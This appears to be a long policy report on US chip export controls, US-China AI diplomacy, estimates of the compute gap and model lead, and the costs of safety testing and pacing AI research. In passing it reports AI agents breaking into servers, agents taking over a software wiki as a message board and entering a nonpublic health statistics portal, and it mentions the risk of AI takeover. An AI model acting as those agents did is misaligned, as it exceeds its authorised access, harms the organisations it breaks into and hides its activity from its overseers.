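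If AI takes a decade or more to change the balance of power, the harms of denying chips have time to build up. Ding warns that the controls may speed up China's development of an independent high-end chip industry and lead companies to rearrange their supply chains to avoid future American controls. The United States would then have less influence when AI mattered most, because it had used that influence early.

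Ding's argument is stronger on national power than on catastrophic risk. A model doesn't have to spread through an economy to break into a company's servers. The attack on Hugging Face came less than two months after his essay and involved agents at a single lab. One of his readers complained that he paid too little attention to recursive self-improvement, which could make the next few years unusually important. But his warning about long-term downsides doesn't depend on slow progress. If the danger lasts beyond 2028, governments will still need ways to influence how China uses compute.

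It is also unclear how much the controls have contributed to China's push into chipmaking. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025), China's strategy of building a domestic supply chain "long predates" the American restrictions on AI chips. Beijing's limits on H200 imports also show that the government wants independence even when American chips are for sale. Controls may still help Chinese chipmakers by guaranteeing them customers, but how much depends on how many advanced chips they can produce.

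Ding also objects on safety grounds that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China, particularly if on-chip verification becomes useful. Such verification would use features built into chips to check how their owners use them, for example whether they are training a larger model than an agreement allows. It would be much easier to arrange if Chinese labs used chips whose design both governments trusted. Ding accepts that the controls might be justified despite this drawback, but he wants their supporters to acknowledge it.

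### A truce between equals

In March 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Washington with its r1 model, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that a closer race was a reason to stop racing. They imagine a 10-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts at mile 9.5 against an opponent at mile 0 should probably run, but if both start at mile 0 and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

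The AI race has no fixed finish line, and a larger lead may bring a larger prize. A country whose AI is 5 percent better than its rival's might gain an extra 5 percent of global output, while one whose AI is 10 percent better might gain 20 percent. In that kind of contest, each step ahead is worth more than the last, so a country already well ahead has good reason to race harder. A country level with its rival gains the least from each extra investment, and the rival can match it.

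This implies that chip controls, if they widen the American lead, make racing more attractive to the United States and a truce less attractive. Amodei argued almost the reverse, that a close race would stop anyone from being careful. The two views are compatible, because near parity can be the best position for agreeing on a truce and also the most dangerous one if talks fail. Whether denial makes the race more dangerous therefore depends largely on whether an agreement is realistic.

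Goldstein and Salib proposed a joint US-China lab, with one chief executive from each country and equal shares in its control and tax revenue. It would have to stay at the frontier so that both countries received the most powerful systems at the same time. Each government would also need to be confident that the other was not hiding a better model. They cite as a precedent New START, the nuclear treaty under which the United States and Russia checked each other's arsenals, although its verification broke down after the invasion of Ukraine. A joint lab is far from current policy, and it would do little to make the shared models safe unless the two governments agreed on how to test them.

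### Beijing's response and the September summit

Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier ends with an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments. In Beijing's first reaction, on September 14, 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would "only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance". President Trump rejected a slowdown the same day, writing that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Forlini (2026) reports both responses in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* and adds that many in China saw the proposal as an attempt to keep the American lead.

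*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report for the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who think Americans on both sides of the pacing debate want to contain China. They warn that this attitude could split the global AI supply chain. The Global Times reflects the government's interests, but the suspicion has some basis. Amodei was asking for tighter chip controls and pacing at the same time, so China could expect to be asked to slow down when it was already short of compute.

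This only partly supports the view that denial makes cooperation harder. A government trying to catch up has other reasons to reject a slowdown, and nobody can know whether Beijing would have responded better without the controls.

The controls also did not prevent talks. The two governments had held no official AI talks since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but in May 2026 Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to resume them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors. American officials then hoped for a joint working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate, but ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*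 (2026) reports that, after many delays, AI was only one topic at a pre-summit meeting that also covered trade and other issues.

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he said AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. The two leaders agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The official statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Neither government agreed to limit its AI development or to let the other inspect its labs.

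The channel, which the press compared to a nuclear hotline, could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If runaway agents from an American lab broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might think the US government had ordered the attack. A quick warning could stop them from retaliating, but only if they believed it, and a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message.

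Bessent wants a channel through which each government can quickly alert the other if one of its country's models is involved in a serious incident. As of November 17, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An American official could pass on only what the labs reported, so the channel depends partly on domestic reporting rules.

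### Negotiating from strength

Supporters of denial reply that the compute advantage gives the United States bargaining power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends combining talks with pressure, because Beijing is largely unwilling to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. On this view, lifting the controls as a goodwill gesture would remove China's main reason to negotiate. Mark Beall makes the case more optimistically in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, written as the leaders met in May.

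Beall also recalls remarking in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. His Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." A weaker country may fear that an agreement will lock in its weakness, so American strength could bring China into negotiations but also make it reluctant to sign.

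The leverage from chip controls is useful only if the US government asks for something in return, and so far it has asked for very little on safety. When it decided in late 2025 to allow more chip sales, Trump did not appear to have received anything from China in exchange, according to the Carnegie Endowment analysis. The H200 rules that followed set no safety terms for Chinese labs' models. Neither the Biden administration nor the Trump administration presented its controls as pressure for a mutual slowdown. The controls could become a bargaining chip for reducing catastrophic risk, but the US government has not used them that way.

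### Trading throttling for limits

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), an October essay, Goldstein and Salib propose using this leverage. They argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that limits both countries. Restricting China's access to compute is the obvious way to carry out such a threat. They had earlier contrasted their joint lab with chip restrictions, so this proposal gives pressure a larger role.

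A threat could change the payoffs above. Suppose Beijing expects racing alone to be worth 12, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual restraint to be worth 10. It would then sign an agreement and cheat. If the United States could detect the cheating and respond by slowing Chinese labs, racing alone might be worth only 8, and Beijing would do better to keep the agreement. The threat would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, at least for China.

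The United States is also tempted to race while its rival holds back. If American labs stay free to race, China gets 0 by agreeing to hold back, because it would be holding back alone, and 1 by refusing. Washington could try to make refusal even worse for China, but that would put China in the position that Katzke and Futerman consider most likely to lead to war. A better offer is to limit American labs too, under rules that Chinese officials can check, so that China gets 10 by agreeing. China has some leverage, such as its export controls on rare earths, but it can't restrict American labs as easily as the United States can restrict Chinese ones.

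American politicians who fear falling behind would object to these limits. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks they overestimate China's abilities, and compares their fear to the mistaken Cold War belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. If he is right, the United States can safely accept limits while it negotiates, and has less need to deny China chips.

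The threat has to be conditional, because Beijing gains nothing by agreeing if the United States will restrict Chinese compute anyway. Washington must therefore be willing to ease the controls in return for verified restraint. It can't take back chips that buyers already have, so its main leverage is future sales, rented computing power and chipmaking tools. If Ding is right about China's chip industry, that leverage will weaken with time. Beijing already limits H200 imports by choice, so threatening to withhold them may have little effect.

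Congress would also have to give an agency the power to enforce a binding limit at home, such as Amodei's waiting period for new models, before American negotiators could promise one.

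## How large a lead export controls produce

All of the arguments about chip controls depend on how far ahead the controls keep American labs. A short lead leaves no time for safety work, and a very long one might frighten Beijing. The lead depends partly on the compute gap, the ratio of US developers' available computing power to Chinese developers'. Current estimates put the gap at about seven to one and the lead at about seven months, but the matching numbers are a coincidence. Export controls mainly affect the gap, and widening it doesn't lengthen the lead proportionally.

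### Measuring the compute gap

The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States has received 72 percent of AI compute since 2022, about seven times China's share of roughly 10 percent, which includes chips China makes itself. The estimate counts chips by location, so China's share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which makes the gap look larger than it is. The US share excludes American companies' data centers abroad, which makes the gap look smaller.

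Some published ratios are much larger because they compare chip production. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022) in 2026, and Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce the equivalent of 880,000. Nvidia's output would be roughly 25 times Huawei's. But Chinese developers also use imported, smuggled and rented chips, so their disadvantage in compute is smaller than that.

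Forecasts also vary with the assumed policy. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that the American advantage would be 31-fold with no exports or smuggling, but less than fourfold if Nvidia sold China the B30A, a weaker version of its Blackwell chip.

### Measuring the lead

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to compare American and Chinese models. It finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14.

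These figures are less precise than they look, because labs release models only every few weeks or months. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to measure the lag despite these gaps. Suppose the best American model scores 150 in January and a new one scores 156 in June, and a Chinese model scores 153 in September. The Chinese lab is eight months behind if measured against the January model and three months behind if measured against the June model. A straight line between the two American models passes 153 in mid-March, which gives a lag of about five and a half months. The blogger prefers to fit smooth lines like this.

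Epoch AI's figures imply two different estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI reports that the gap has averaged four months, or 8 points on its index, in 2026. But it also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The frontier may have risen faster than its trend this year, or the two methods may treat the steps between releases differently.

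*US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) gives a very different impression. It covers Stanford's annual AI Index and reports a gap of 2.7 percent between the two countries' top models. A gap that small can still represent several months of work. On Epoch AI's index, 2.7 percent of a score of 152 is about 4 points, which the frontier usually takes three to four months to gain.

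The lead may now be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightens chip controls and labs crack down on distillation. All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, so they miss any advantage American labs have in unreleased models.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios

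The most recent forecasts of the compute gap come from Rhodium Group, which compared two policies in December 2026. It defines the gap as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including compute they rent elsewhere.

In the first scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the large US cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7x in 2027, then falls to 5x by 2030, or to 3x if China also succeeds in expanding its own chip production.

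In the second scenario, the government strictly enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. The gap doubles from 6x to 12x in 2027. By 2030 it reaches 17x if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but falls to 5x if production grows quickly.

The US lead in 2030 could be 5x under strict enforcement if Chinese chipmaking is strong, or under a transactional policy if it is weak. Strict enforcement produces a lead 3.4 times as large as the transactional policy does if Chinese production is weak (17 ÷ 5), but only about 1.7 times as large if it is strong (5 ÷ 3).

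Rhodium thinks a muddled path between the two is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep the government from fully committing to either. The 2030 forecasts are therefore best read as outer limits.

### Converting the gap into months

A simple formula turns a ratio into time. If Chinese compute multiplies by a fixed factor each year, we can work out how long it will take to reach today's American level:

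months = 12 × ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth in compute)

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a 12x gap amounts to a lead of about 20 months and a 3x gap to about 9. That growth rate is close to how fast the largest training runs grew in the years up to 2024, but it is too high for the supply of chips today. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a higher rate, 3.3-fold, for the world's total AI compute, but that rate is measured from 2022 and so includes the surge of 2023.

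When growth is slower, the country that is behind takes longer to close the same gap. The table applies all three rates to Rhodium's scenarios.

| Gap | Where it occurs in Rhodium's scenarios | Months at 4.5x growth | Months at 3.3x growth | Months at 2.5x growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Transactional policy in 2030, strong Chinese production | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| 5x | Transactional policy in 2030, weak production; or strict enforcement, strong production | 13 | 16 | 21 |
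| 6x | Before strict enforcement takes effect | 14 | 18 | 23 |
| 7x | Transactional policy in 2027 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
| 12x | Strict enforcement in 2027 | 20 | 25 | 33 |
| 17x | Strict enforcement in 2030, weak production | 23 | 28 | 37 |

At the current growth rate, a 7x gap should be worth about 25 months. The observed lead is seven. The formula omits several things that could account for the difference:

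- It assumes that a country's models are as good as its total compute allows, although no single lab has all the chips.
- It leaves out better algorithms, which let a lab do more with the same chips.
- It assumes that Chinese labs learn nothing from American models.
- It takes processing speed from specification sheets and ignores memory, networking and software.
- It assumes that Chinese compute will grow at the same rate as the world's, which stricter controls would prevent.

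The last two omissions make the formula understate the lead, and the others make it overstate the lead.

### Smuggling and remote access

Smuggled and rented chips narrow the compute gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90 percent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

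Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips in public allegations of diversion, then adjusted for false claims and undetected cases. It assumed that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of the trade, a guess based partly on tax evasion. This method gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by how much each probably sells, which gave about 700,000. Their rough agreement is reassuring, but both estimates rely on thin reporting about a hidden market.

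In the best-documented case, federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China within about two months in the spring of 2025, and implies that most of the rest also reached China.

Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Some mismatch between countries' records is normal, because China lists where goods were made and Taiwan lists where it ships them. But the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which points to AI hardware. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips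 have ended up in China. If each chip and its share of the servers and cooling draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts corresponds to 750,000 to a million chips.

Investigators can trace only a small part of this trade shipment by shipment. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total.

Remote access may matter more than smuggling. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on controlled chips in Southeast Asian data centers. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing a South China Morning Post report, puts China's compute from foreign clouds at the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out in October, before the new rule on remote access.

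Much more compute is available to rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are commercially available.

Until November the US government had left remote access to chips open, perhaps on purpose. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May that officials could have restricted it through conditions on chip export licenses but had not. It suggested that they might see advantages in monitoring what Chinese companies did, keeping their business, and being able to threaten a cutoff later.

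Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Smuggling added about 0.66 million, and renting has added perhaps another million since. Without smuggling and renting, Chinese developers would have had less than half as much compute. The dates don't match exactly, but this fits Rhodium's forecast that strict enforcement would double the gap. At current growth rates, doubling the gap adds about nine months to the lead in the formula.

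The remote access rule could work faster than a crackdown on smuggling, because the government can cut off access to rented chips but can't recover chips that smugglers have already delivered.

### Why a large gap gives a short lead

Rhodium's 6x and 7x gaps already include the compute that Chinese firms rent, so renting doesn't explain why the lead is only about seven months. Distillation, shared algorithms and how companies divide their chips explain more.

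**Distillation** lets a lab benefit from an American company's compute without having the chips. In the most prominent case involving a named model, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Anthropic says Chinese labs use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers. It has an interest in the complaint because it sells those models, but some of its evidence comes from China. A former ByteDance researcher said labs there use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines, and an article in a state-owned outlet called it a "back door" they depend on.

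Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months distillation saves. Distillation probably helps a lab stay close behind the frontier more than it helps the lab take the lead, since the lab needs a stronger model to copy. It also takes compute, and Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to make it less effective.

**Algorithms** spread through papers, open models and people who change jobs, and chip controls stop none of these. Chinese labs also develop their own. The best-known example is DeepSeek's V3, which, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, introduced several new methods that made models much cheaper to train and run. Stanford HAI reports that better selection of training data helped OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly documented American model, match xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

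If better algorithms triple what a lab can do with each chip every year, and Chinese labs get the same improvements at the same time, then a chip supply growing 2.5-fold a year makes effective compute grow 7.5-fold a year (2.5 × 3). A 7x gap is then a lead of about 12 months, compared with 25 from chip growth alone, and a 12x gap is a lead of about 15 months, compared with 33.

Anthropic argues that more compute leads to better algorithms, which is a good reason to expect the lead to grow if American labs keep their discoveries secret. But a discovery that everyone learns about within weeks gives its inventor very little advantage.

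**The division of chips** between companies and uses matters because a lab trains a model with its own chips, not the whole country's. For this reason, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects a fivefold advantage in compute to produce a lead of only three to six months. It estimates that Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, also finds that most of the world's AI compute is used outside the frontier labs. Even within a lab, many chips serve customers and so aren't available to train the next model.

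Suppose the United States has 7 units of compute and China has 1. If the largest American project gets 10 percent of its country's compute and the largest Chinese project gets 40 percent, the two projects have 0.7 and 0.4 units. The American project's lead is only 1.75x, or about seven months at current growth rates. China has not concentrated its chips this much, but it could, and chip controls would then do less to slow its best lab.

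IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that 280,000 H200s would bring DeepSeek's compute up to that of Colossus 2, xAI's giant data center, in March. Giving one lab half of the roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would narrow the US lead far more than spreading them across dozens of companies.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than individual training runs. A country short of chips can still train one excellent model, but it will have trouble running many experiments or serving hundreds of millions of users. These limits put it at a disadvantage in economic and military competition, but they offer less protection against catastrophic misuse, for which one dangerous open-weight model may be enough.

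### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics say any lead from export controls will be temporary because the controls push China to build its own chips. Brookings' *Ball game's over* cites Huawei, which lost access to American technology and in 2023 announced a phone with an advanced processor made in China by SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* concedes that the controls gained time but argues that they also produced an innovation ecosystem free of Western influence.

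Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute after tighter controls on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, interrupted official exports. The controls gave Huawei customers who would probably have preferred to buy from Nvidia.

But Huawei can't make enough chips to replace what those customers lost. It is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Half use slower memory, and about 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Chinese factories will supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could fall from just under 4 percent of Nvidia's now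 to around 1 percent and stay there through 2028.

Smuggling more memory wouldn't close the gap either. Even with ten times as much smuggled memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

Other estimates are similar. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a forecast that puts Huawei's 2026 output at about 1 to 2 percent of American production. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

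Export controls on finished chips give Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei more customers and more reason to invest, but controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how much they can produce. As long as memory is the bottleneck, extra demand can't raise output much, so the claim that controls have sped up Chinese self-sufficiency looks wrong for this decade.

It is harder to reject for the 2030s. Rhodium's strict scenario ends in a gap of either 17x or 5x, depending on Chinese production, so faster progress in that production could undo most of what the controls gain. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concluded that controls could at best slow and disrupt China's efforts to build a rival to Nvidia and TSMC.

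Selling China more American chips might not slow its push for self-sufficiency. Beijing already limits those imports, and an executive at a large Chinese cloud company dismissed the idea that they would have this effect. However, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is full of bugs. Software improves when more people use it, so cutting off Nvidia's chips could, over many years, help Huawei fix one of its main weaknesses.

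### How much of the lead comes from the controls

The United States would probably be ahead even without export controls, because its companies have far more money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in a single year. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Talent probably explains less of the lead, since even Anthropic describes the researchers at Chinese labs as world-class.

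The best test would compare the lead before and after the controls, but Epoch AI's figures begin in 2023, after the first controls. Some direct evidence suggests that the controls slow Chinese labs down. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model. Chinese executives also often complain of a compute shortage and blame export controls for it.

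Spending figures allow a rough estimate of the controls' effect. AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. If both groups could buy the same chips at the same prices, the compute gap would be about 4x instead of the actual 7x or so. On the logarithmic scale that converts ratios into months, a 4x gap accounts for about 70 percent of a 7x gap (ln 4 ÷ ln 7), which leaves about 30 percent for the controls and Beijing's own import limits together. The controls' share could be larger, because Chinese companies might have spent more if better chips had been available.

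IFP's forecast implies that export controls account for more of the gap. If policy alone can move the gap from 4x to 31x, it accounts for about 60 percent of the larger figure on a log scale. Rhodium's scenarios for 2030 imply 32 to 43 percent, but they compare strict controls with looser ones rather than with an open market.

If the controls account for 30 to 60 percent of the observed seven-month lead, they have contributed roughly two to four months. The estimate is rough because the effect of the controls can't be neatly separated from the effects of algorithms and distillation. It also reflects controls that let through large numbers of smuggled and rented chips. Any extra delay from the new remote access rule would begin to show in Chinese models released in 2027.

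## What safety rules at home would cost, and whether a lead has led to restraint

Opponents of domestic safety rules say the rules would make the United States lose its lead, and a lead of about seven months would be easy to lose. But the delay depends on the rule. Requiring labs to test their models and report the results would delay them by days. A rule that slowed their research could set them back a year or more, though Chinese labs might slow down too.

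### What testing and disclosure cost

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated the cost of rules like those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two AI safety bills most discussed over the previous year. Such rules require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could attack infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and tell the government about any that could.

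Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run such tests, spend $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay higher salaries, so he assumed that OpenAI would need $25 million to do the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train. At the lower figure, testing would add 0.1% to the cost of the training run.

People at AI labs told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested an estimate of 1 percent of training costs. He added another 1 percent for third-party audits and chips that report their location, which safety advocates would probably ask for next. With those costs, 2 percent in total, American developers who could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

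The supply of AI chips is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so developers would wait only about eight days for 2 percent more compute. If Alexander's figure is ten times too low, they would need 20 percent more and wait about ten weeks.

Alexander compares a 2 percent rise in training costs with a proposal to sell China one of Nvidia's better chips, which would have cut the American compute advantage from at least 10x to about 2x. On a log scale, the chip sale would have reduced the advantage about 80 times as much. Yet David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when Alexander was writing, opposed safety rules and worked to dismantle export controls.

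In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan accepts most of these points but thinks Alexander has counted the wrong costs, because other people have to wait for evaluators, answer their questions and change plans, and every delay hurts a lab that improves its models by constant iteration. His example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but which he says slows the business by far more than 2.5 percent. He also expects rules to grow once they exist, as financial regulation did after 2008 and aviation security did after the September 11 attacks.

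Krishnan is probably right that delay matters more than the testing budget, and the lab employees told Alexander much the same. But Krishnan doesn't measure how much Facebook's lawyers slow the company down, and he notes that it presumably thinks they are worth having. Tests for catastrophic risk would also apply to a handful of models, while a legal department deals with the whole business. Krishnan concludes that most current proposals don't seem burdensome enough to hold the country back.

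Some safety rules could even lengthen the lead. Alexander points out that security measures to keep a dangerous model inside a data center also keep Chinese spies out. Krishnan replies that labs already protect their model weights because the weights are worth billions of dollars. But commercial incentives may not be enough against a foreign intelligence service. RAND research from 2024 found that frontier labs were not on track to defend themselves against one.

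### What slowing down costs

A speed limit on AI development burdens labs more than a safety test does because it works by slowing them down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a two-part limit on how labs use their chips, and one part would burden them much more than the other.

Disclosure would be a light burden on labs. Each lab would regularly report how it divides its compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean's example lab devotes 64 percent to capabilities research, 19 percent to serving customers and 4 percent to other research, such as work on safety. A cap on the share that goes to capabilities research would be a heavy burden. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a runaway period of AI-driven AI research, by about a year. They think a year would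 probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to put stronger measures in place.

A lab under this cap could use the chips it took out of research to serve more customers, so its research would slow but it would not necessarily lose revenue.

The table compares the proposals with a seven-month lead, assuming that Chinese labs keep up their present pace. It includes the waiting periods that Anthropic has adopted and Amodei has proposed for every lab, over the six generations of models that Häggström assumed.

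| Rule | Time lost by American labs | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and disclosure, at 2% of training costs | about 8 days | 4% |
| 14-day wait for each generation | up to 84 days | 40% |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | about 12 months | 170% |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each generation | up to 12–18 months | 170–260% |

IFP suggests postponing the more burdensome measures until the country needs them. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A lab that crossed a threshold would then have an incentive to move chips and staff to other work, such as new applications of its existing models. This would avoid an unnecessary slowdown. But somebody has to notice when a lab crosses a threshold, so the approach still depends on the less burdensome rules already being in force.

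### Forethought's case that the US can afford to pace

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow its research and still stay ahead. His analysis for the research group Forethought assumes that slowing down would improve safety and considers only the effect on American power. In his view, the main American advantage is a roughly nine-to-one lead in compute, which the country would keep even if its labs did less research.

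More compute speeds up research because a lab can run more experiments at once and use more copies of its own models as researchers. The gain is less than proportional, since some experiments must wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. These figures are consistent with research speed rising with the square root of compute (√3.5 ≈ 1.87).

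By that rule, the American lab could match its rival's speed with 29 percent of its own compute (1 ÷ 3.5). If it used 57 percent, it would have twice the rival's research compute and work about 1.4 times as fast. It could use the remaining chips for safety, security or customers.

This gives a rough idea of how strict a cap the country could set without falling behind in research speed. Suppose a Chinese lab, like the example lab above, devotes 64 percent of its compute to capabilities research. The American lab could cut its own share from 64 percent to about 18 percent (64 ÷ 3.5) before the Chinese lab's research became faster. The 15 percent cap is slightly stricter than that.

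Nine to one is a high estimate of the national gap. Epoch AI puts it at about seven to one, and RAND gave shares of 77 and 12 percent in 2025, which is a little over six to one. If the gap between labs shrinks in proportion, a seven-to-one national ratio gives American labs a speed advantage of about 1.7x.

A bigger problem is that a 1.9x advantage in research speed ought to make the lead grow quickly, but the lead has averaged seven months since 2023 and is still about that long. Parrack's estimate applies only when the two labs' models are equally good. A lab that is behind can copy the leader's methods and train on its outputs, which seems to have made up for most of the Chinese labs' shortage of chips.

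How much of its lead the United States would lose by pacing therefore depends on how much of that help would end if American labs slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important number is the gap that would remain during a slowdown. They separate the capabilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect domestic pacing to slow China too, because its labs would have weaker models to distill and less advanced algorithms to steal.

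If American labs had a seven-month lead and stopped improving their models for a year, China would catch up by the end of that year unless the pause slowed Chinese progress by more than five-twelfths, or about 42 percent. Nobody has measured how much a pause would slow Chinese progress, and Chinese labs could keep using smuggled chips.

Parrack also thinks careful development may add very little time, because accidents cause delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Its agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a nonpublic Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents. Avoiding such setbacks could easily save enough time to make up for better testing, but probably not for a one-year delay.

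### Three ways the argument could fail

Parrack considers three objections. The first is that China can pool its compute and the United States can't. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* independently makes the same point, arguing that to match American capabilities, China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab. It judged that China had enough chips to match the leading American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000, and possibly to keep pace as they grew to 300,000 or 500,000. It expected a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, which would be much harder for China to assemble.

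China could remove most of the advantage that Parrack describes by pooling its compute. It has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. If it put half of that into one project, the project would have 5 percent of the world total, as much as OpenAI has on AI Futures Project's lower estimate and a third of what Google has. This would be a large sacrifice for Chinese companies, which would have to give up chips that serve their customers. American labs could respond by sharing resources, but they might face antitrust trouble.

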